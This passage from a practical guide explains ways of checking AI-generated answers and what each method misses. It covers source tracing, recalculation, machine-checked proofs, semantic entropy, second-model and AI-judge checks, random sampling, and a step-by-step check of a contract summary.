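People can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the Shi study, unassisted people were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always chose the human answer would have corrected many of Sonnet's mistakes but still scored lower than Sonnet.

As models improve, a larger share of disagreements between a person and a model will come from the person's mistake. Test writers make mistakes too. Some of the airline tasks that the Princeton researchers had to drop had wrong answer keys, which could mark a correct agent as wrong. Someone who disagrees with a capable model should recheck both answers.

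## Ways of checking an answer, and what each one misses

How many errors people catch depends partly on how they check. In June, the analytics company Databox gave business users an AI-written summary with three planted errors, along with the underlying data. *Using AI You Don’t Trust* (Databox, 2026) reports that 5% found all three errors, 51% found one and 25% found none. It also reports that 28% marked something correct as an error. People who normally recalculated AI figures from the source data caught nearly three times as many errors as those who normally asked a second AI system. But only 23% had gone back to the data in the previous month, while 37% had asked a second system.

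The survey covered just over 100 people, so only about two dozen had gone back to the data, and they may simply be better with numbers. Databox also sells software that connects AI to company data. The result is still plausible, because recalculating a figure checks it against the data, while asking another model only checks it against that model's output.

### Tracing claims to their sources

To trace an answer, the reader splits it into claims, opens the source for each one and finds the passage that supports it. Details such as numbers, dates, people and conditions have to match too. If a summary of the supply contract says that clause 14 lets either side leave on 30 days' notice, the reader should read all of clause 14, because the next sentence may limit that right to the first year.

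Comparing an answer with the sources it cites reveals invented sources, altered quotations and claims that go further than the source. It would have caught the fake rulings in Sethi's brief and the nonexistent books in the *Chicago Sun-Times*. It takes less than a minute when the answer gives a clause number, but it can take an hour when the answer cites a long report without a page number.

Tracing can't find omissions, because it starts from what is in the answer. The AI-drafted medical notes that Asgari and colleagues studied left out relevant content and added unsupported statements. A doctor who traced every sentence back to the recording could have found all the unsupported statements and still not noticed what was missing. To find omissions, the reader has to start from the source and look for each important point in the answer.

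Checking an answer against its sources misses errors in the sources and bias in how they were chosen. Someone who confirms that five studies support a treatment won't learn about six others that found no benefit.

### Redoing the sums and running the code

Users can recalculate figures in a spreadsheet and run code on inputs for which they already know the right output. They can also check dates with a date calculator. For example, if a supply contract renews on 1 March 2027 and requires 60 days' notice, the last day to give notice is 31 December 2026. If a summary says 1 January, a user can find the one-day error in seconds.

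The calculator won't show whether 60 was the right number to enter. If the contract counts working days, the deadline is in early December or sooner. Redoing the calculation catches arithmetic errors, but not a misread clause or a sensible calculation that answers the wrong question.

Tests of code have a similar weakness. If the same model writes both the program and its tests, it may build one misunderstanding into both, and every test will pass. Users can reduce this risk by writing down a few expected results before they see the code.

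### Machine-checked proof

Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof can cover every input of a stated kind. Someone first writes the property to prove as an exact statement, called a specification. The model then writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean or Rocq, and a small program called a proof checker checks whether each step follows from the ones before. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if the model invents a step, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again.

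Proofs about real software used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude has proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. The researchers derived the specifications from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

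According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantee covers 239 points at which test programs pass data into the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Within those limits, the programs will finish without crashing or misusing memory. They could still produce the wrong output, because nobody specified the right output for most of the libraries.

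The blogger kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, looked for bugs that a proof might miss. Ten AI agents had written lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. This alone doesn't show that the program makes files smaller. A Claude agent ran more than 105 million tests on lean-zip and found no memory errors in its code. But it found a way to crash the part that opens archives, which the proof didn't cover, and a memory error in the Lean runtime, the software on which every Lean program runs.

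In mathematics, the specification is the theorem. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17.4 million lines long and that no human has read it. Six checkers have confirmed the proof, so nobody has to read it to know that the theorem is true, but a person still has to confirm that the statement proved is really the Riemann hypothesis. Novaknown also reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files that OpenAI released with its mathematics papers didn't state the theorem that the paper claimed. A proof checker can't detect this, because it only checks whether the proof establishes the statement in the file.

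### Asking again

Most office work has no exact specification, so people often ask the question again. This can work because a model that is guessing tends to guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Adam Kalai's birthday. The self-consistency method runs the same prompt several times and measures how much the answers agree.

Answers can differ in wording and still agree, so Farquhar and colleagues proposed in *Nature* in 2024 that researchers compare meanings instead. Their measure is called semantic entropy. As *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) describes the steps, a program collects several answers, uses a language model to group those that mean the same, and adds up the probability $p(c_i)$ of each group $c_i$. It then computes

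$$SE = -\sum_{i} p(c_i)\,\log p(c_i)$$

Suppose ten runs on the supply contract produce "60 days" five times, "sixty days" three times and "30 days" twice. The first two answers mean the same thing, so they form one group with 80% of the runs, and the third forms another with 20%. The semantic entropy calculated from these shares is 0.5. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing and 1.6 if they split evenly among five meanings.

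*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) credits the method with strong results across many tasks, but notes that it needs several runs and can't show why a model is uncertain. The method also misses any error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how serious this is in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked four open models trivia and science questions and ran each wrongly answered question another 15 times. If all 16 answers meant the same, they called the mistake self-consistent. The table shows how often each method scored a right answer better than a wrong one. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

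| Method | Errors that varied between runs | Errors repeated every time |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 82% to 92% | 36% to 54% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 67% to 85% | 53% to 75% |

Semantic entropy's low scores follow almost from its definition, because it looks for variation between answers and these errors don't vary. It is more worrying that larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer varying errors than smaller models, but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If this still holds for current models, which are much stronger, a larger share of their remaining errors will reappear when a user asks the same question again.

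Newer models can also be consistent but wrong. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave three of them a table of statistical results for genes and asked which genes met certain thresholds. Each model did each task ten times, and its lists hardly changed between runs. Riasat compared each list with the correct one by dividing the number of genes in both lists by the number in at least one of them. A score of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they share no genes.

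| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genes that pass a strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Genes that pass only a looser one | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last task, each model gave the same list on all ten runs, but only Gemini's was right. GPT-5.2's score is what a list of 20 genes would get if about five were correct. Claude's zeros are probably weak evidence of how well it grasps statistics, because it may not have been reading the table properly. On another task, it listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table. A user who checked only whether the runs agreed would have missed that fault too. The study used a single table, and a spreadsheet filter would have produced the strict-threshold list in seconds.

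Rewording a question can expose errors that repeating it misses. Riasat asked for a top-20 list in two similar ways, and Gemini's two lists shared only about three genes, although each wording gave stable results by itself. One wording emphasized statistical significance more and the other effect size, so some difference was reasonable. Even so, a user who saw both lists would know that the choice of genes depended on something the request hadn't specified.

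It's better to ask again in a new conversation, where the model can't build on its first answer. Asking "Are you sure?" in the original conversation also hints that the user doubts the answer, so the model may change its answer in response.

### Asking a second model

In November, the research company GWI found that some British business leaders were using one AI system to fact-check another (Woollacott, 2026, *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*). In the same survey, 56% said they had made a major decision based on AI output that later turned out to be wrong or misleading, and 26% reported financial losses as a result.

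Comparing two models' answers can't reveal an error that both make. They may have learned the same popular misconception or misread an ambiguous request in the same way. Suppose the first model gets 10 of 100 answers wrong. The comparison reveals nine of those errors if the second model repeats one of them, but only four if it repeats six. The user also has to look into every disagreement where the first model was right and the second was wrong.

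Databox goes too far in dismissing checks by a different model on the grounds that models have the same training text and invent the same kinds of things. Tan and colleagues looked at questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made the same mistake every time, and found that the much larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made that mistake too on only 9.6% of them. These were older models answering short factual questions, and newer models may overlap more. Shi and colleagues found that Sonnet's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. A second copy of the same model is a much weaker check. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their individual error rates doesn't give the chance of a joint failure.

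A model from another developer is therefore fairly good at flagging possible errors, but it can't determine which answer is right. It works best when the user gives it only the original question and documents. If the user also includes the first answer, the second model may accept its argument for the same reasons that the first model produced it.

Many companies show a model the first answer and ask it for a verdict. Researchers call a model used this way an AI judge. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (October 2026) tested how much the verdict depends on the judge's instructions. They worded each instruction in five ways that people agreed meant the same thing. For example, "Is the response understandable?" might become a question about whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend". Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi K2.5, then judged answers from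 12 datasets.

When the wording stayed fixed and the models ran with almost no randomness, agreement across repeated runs was 0.89, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to 0.24 according to the paper's text, although the figures in its results table average 0.40. Human raters who saw the same rewordings scored about 0.80.

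The wording mattered more for some questions than for others. Verdicts on whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence were fairly stable, with an average of 0.69, while verdicts on the general quality of a conversation averaged 0.26. A user will therefore get a steadier verdict by asking whether clause 14 supports a sentence than by asking whether the summary is good.

Even with identical wording, agreement fell to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7, so someone who uses an ordinary chatbot as a judge might get a different verdict just by asking again. The main tests didn't include the strongest current models. The study did compare GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, but it measured how far the two agreed with each other, which doesn't show how sensitive GPT-5.1 is to wording.

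Pooling the verdicts from all five wordings helps, but it takes five times as many queries. On one dataset, keeping only the verdicts produced by more than half of the wordings raised the correlation with human scores from 0.42 to 0.63. But that rule discards cases with no majority, which are probably the hardest and made up about 41% of the cases with more than two possible scores. When the researchers kept those cases and used the average score instead, the correlation rose by 0.19 on that dataset and by only 0.03 and 0.04 on two others. They didn't test whether asking five times with the same wording would have helped as much.

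### Checking a sample of a large batch

A company that has AI summarise 10,000 contracts can't check them all, but it can check some at random and estimate the error rate. Suppose a share $p$ of the summaries contain an error. The chance that $n$ random checks find none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

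If the company checks 60 summaries and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the summaries contain an error. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Random checks, no errors found | Highest likely error rate | Faulty summaries in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Up to 1,000 |
| 60 | 5% | Up to 500 |
| 300 | 1% | Up to 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Up to 10 |

If one of the 60 checks finds an error, the limit rises to nearly 8%. The rule also works only if checkers notice every error. If they catch only half, the limit after 60 clean checks is 10%.

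The sample has to be random, because the first 60 files in a folder may all come from one supplier whose contracts are unusually simple. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible security flaws in 281 open-source projects by May. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 90.8%. If those 1,900 were a random sample, about 1,940 of the 21,119 unreviewed reports would be false alarms, but the published figures don't show that the sample was random. If reviewers began with the most convincing reports, the rest will include more false alarms. Even a random sample of the reports couldn't show how many real flaws the model missed.

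Sampling also tends to miss rare mistakes, even very expensive ones. If one summary in 500 contains a disastrous error, a batch of 10,000 has 20 such errors, and 60 random checks have an 89% chance of missing them all. A company can deal with this by checking every contract above a certain value and sampling the rest.

### Making the task easier to check

Users can make all of these checks easier by planning for them before sending the prompt. One way is to try the prompt on cases with known answers. A company could run it on 20 old contracts and compare the results with a lawyer's existing list of their deadlines. This finds systematic faults, such as a prompt that leads the model to ignore dates in appendices. But by the rule of three, 20 perfect results are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 15%, and the test doesn't measure how well the prompt works on other kinds of contract.

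Asking for a quotation with each claim and the intermediate results of each calculation also helps. The user can then compare the claim with the quotation and find the step where a calculation went wrong. The prompt should also let the system reply that the document doesn't give an answer. Pan and colleagues would count that reply as a success when the information is missing. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its conclusion, so a clear explanation is weaker evidence than a quotation the user can look up.

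Splitting a task into steps lets people correct a mistake before later steps depend on it. An agent might list the relevant clauses, then calculate the dates, then enter them in a calendar, with a person checking the results between steps. This takes longer, and it won't help if the person approves each step without reading it or if the mistake is in how the steps fit together.

Pan and colleagues recommend retesting after a change to the prompt, the workflow, the model or its tools. If the team keeps the 20 known contracts, it can easily run them again the same afternoon.

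### Checking the contract summary

For the twelve-page supply contract, the prompt should ask for the clause number, an exact quotation and the calculation behind each deadline. It makes sense to do the quickest checks first, because if one fails, the whole list may need redoing and any slower checks already done would be wasted.

| Step | What it finds | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the contract for each quotation | Invented or altered wording | A real quotation that another clause overrides |
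| 2. Read each quotation beside its deadline | The wrong number, or the wrong party | A condition elsewhere in the contract |
| 3. Recalculate the dates | 1 January instead of 31 December | Working days treated as calendar days |
| 4. Search the contract for "days", "notice", "within" and "no later than" | Missing deadlines | A duty to act "promptly", or a date in a separate file |
| 5. Have another developer's model make its own list from the contract | Other missing or disputed deadlines | Anything both models overlooked |
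| 6. Read the clauses on renewal, termination and penalties in full | Exceptions to the most expensive deadlines | Smaller mistakes elsewhere |

When the two lists in step 5 differ, the user can resolve the difference by reading the contract. Asking a third model to vote would add little, and asking the first system whether it is sure, or a judge to score the summary out of ten, would add even less.

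If a single contract of this length is important, it is simpler to do steps 1 and 3 and then read all of it with the list alongside. Twelve pages are about 6,000 words, which most people can read in under half an hour. Reading the contract replaces the other four steps and is more likely to turn up a missing deadline. The full sequence is more useful for a contract of 200 pages.

With 500 such contracts, the company should first test the prompt on the 20 known ones. A program can then do steps 1 and 3 for all 500, and flag any contract where a search term appears in a clause that the list doesn't mention. A person should read every contract whose accidental renewal would be expensive, and a random 60 of the others. If the list gives the wrong notice period for any of those 60, the company should find the cause and search the rest for the same mistake.
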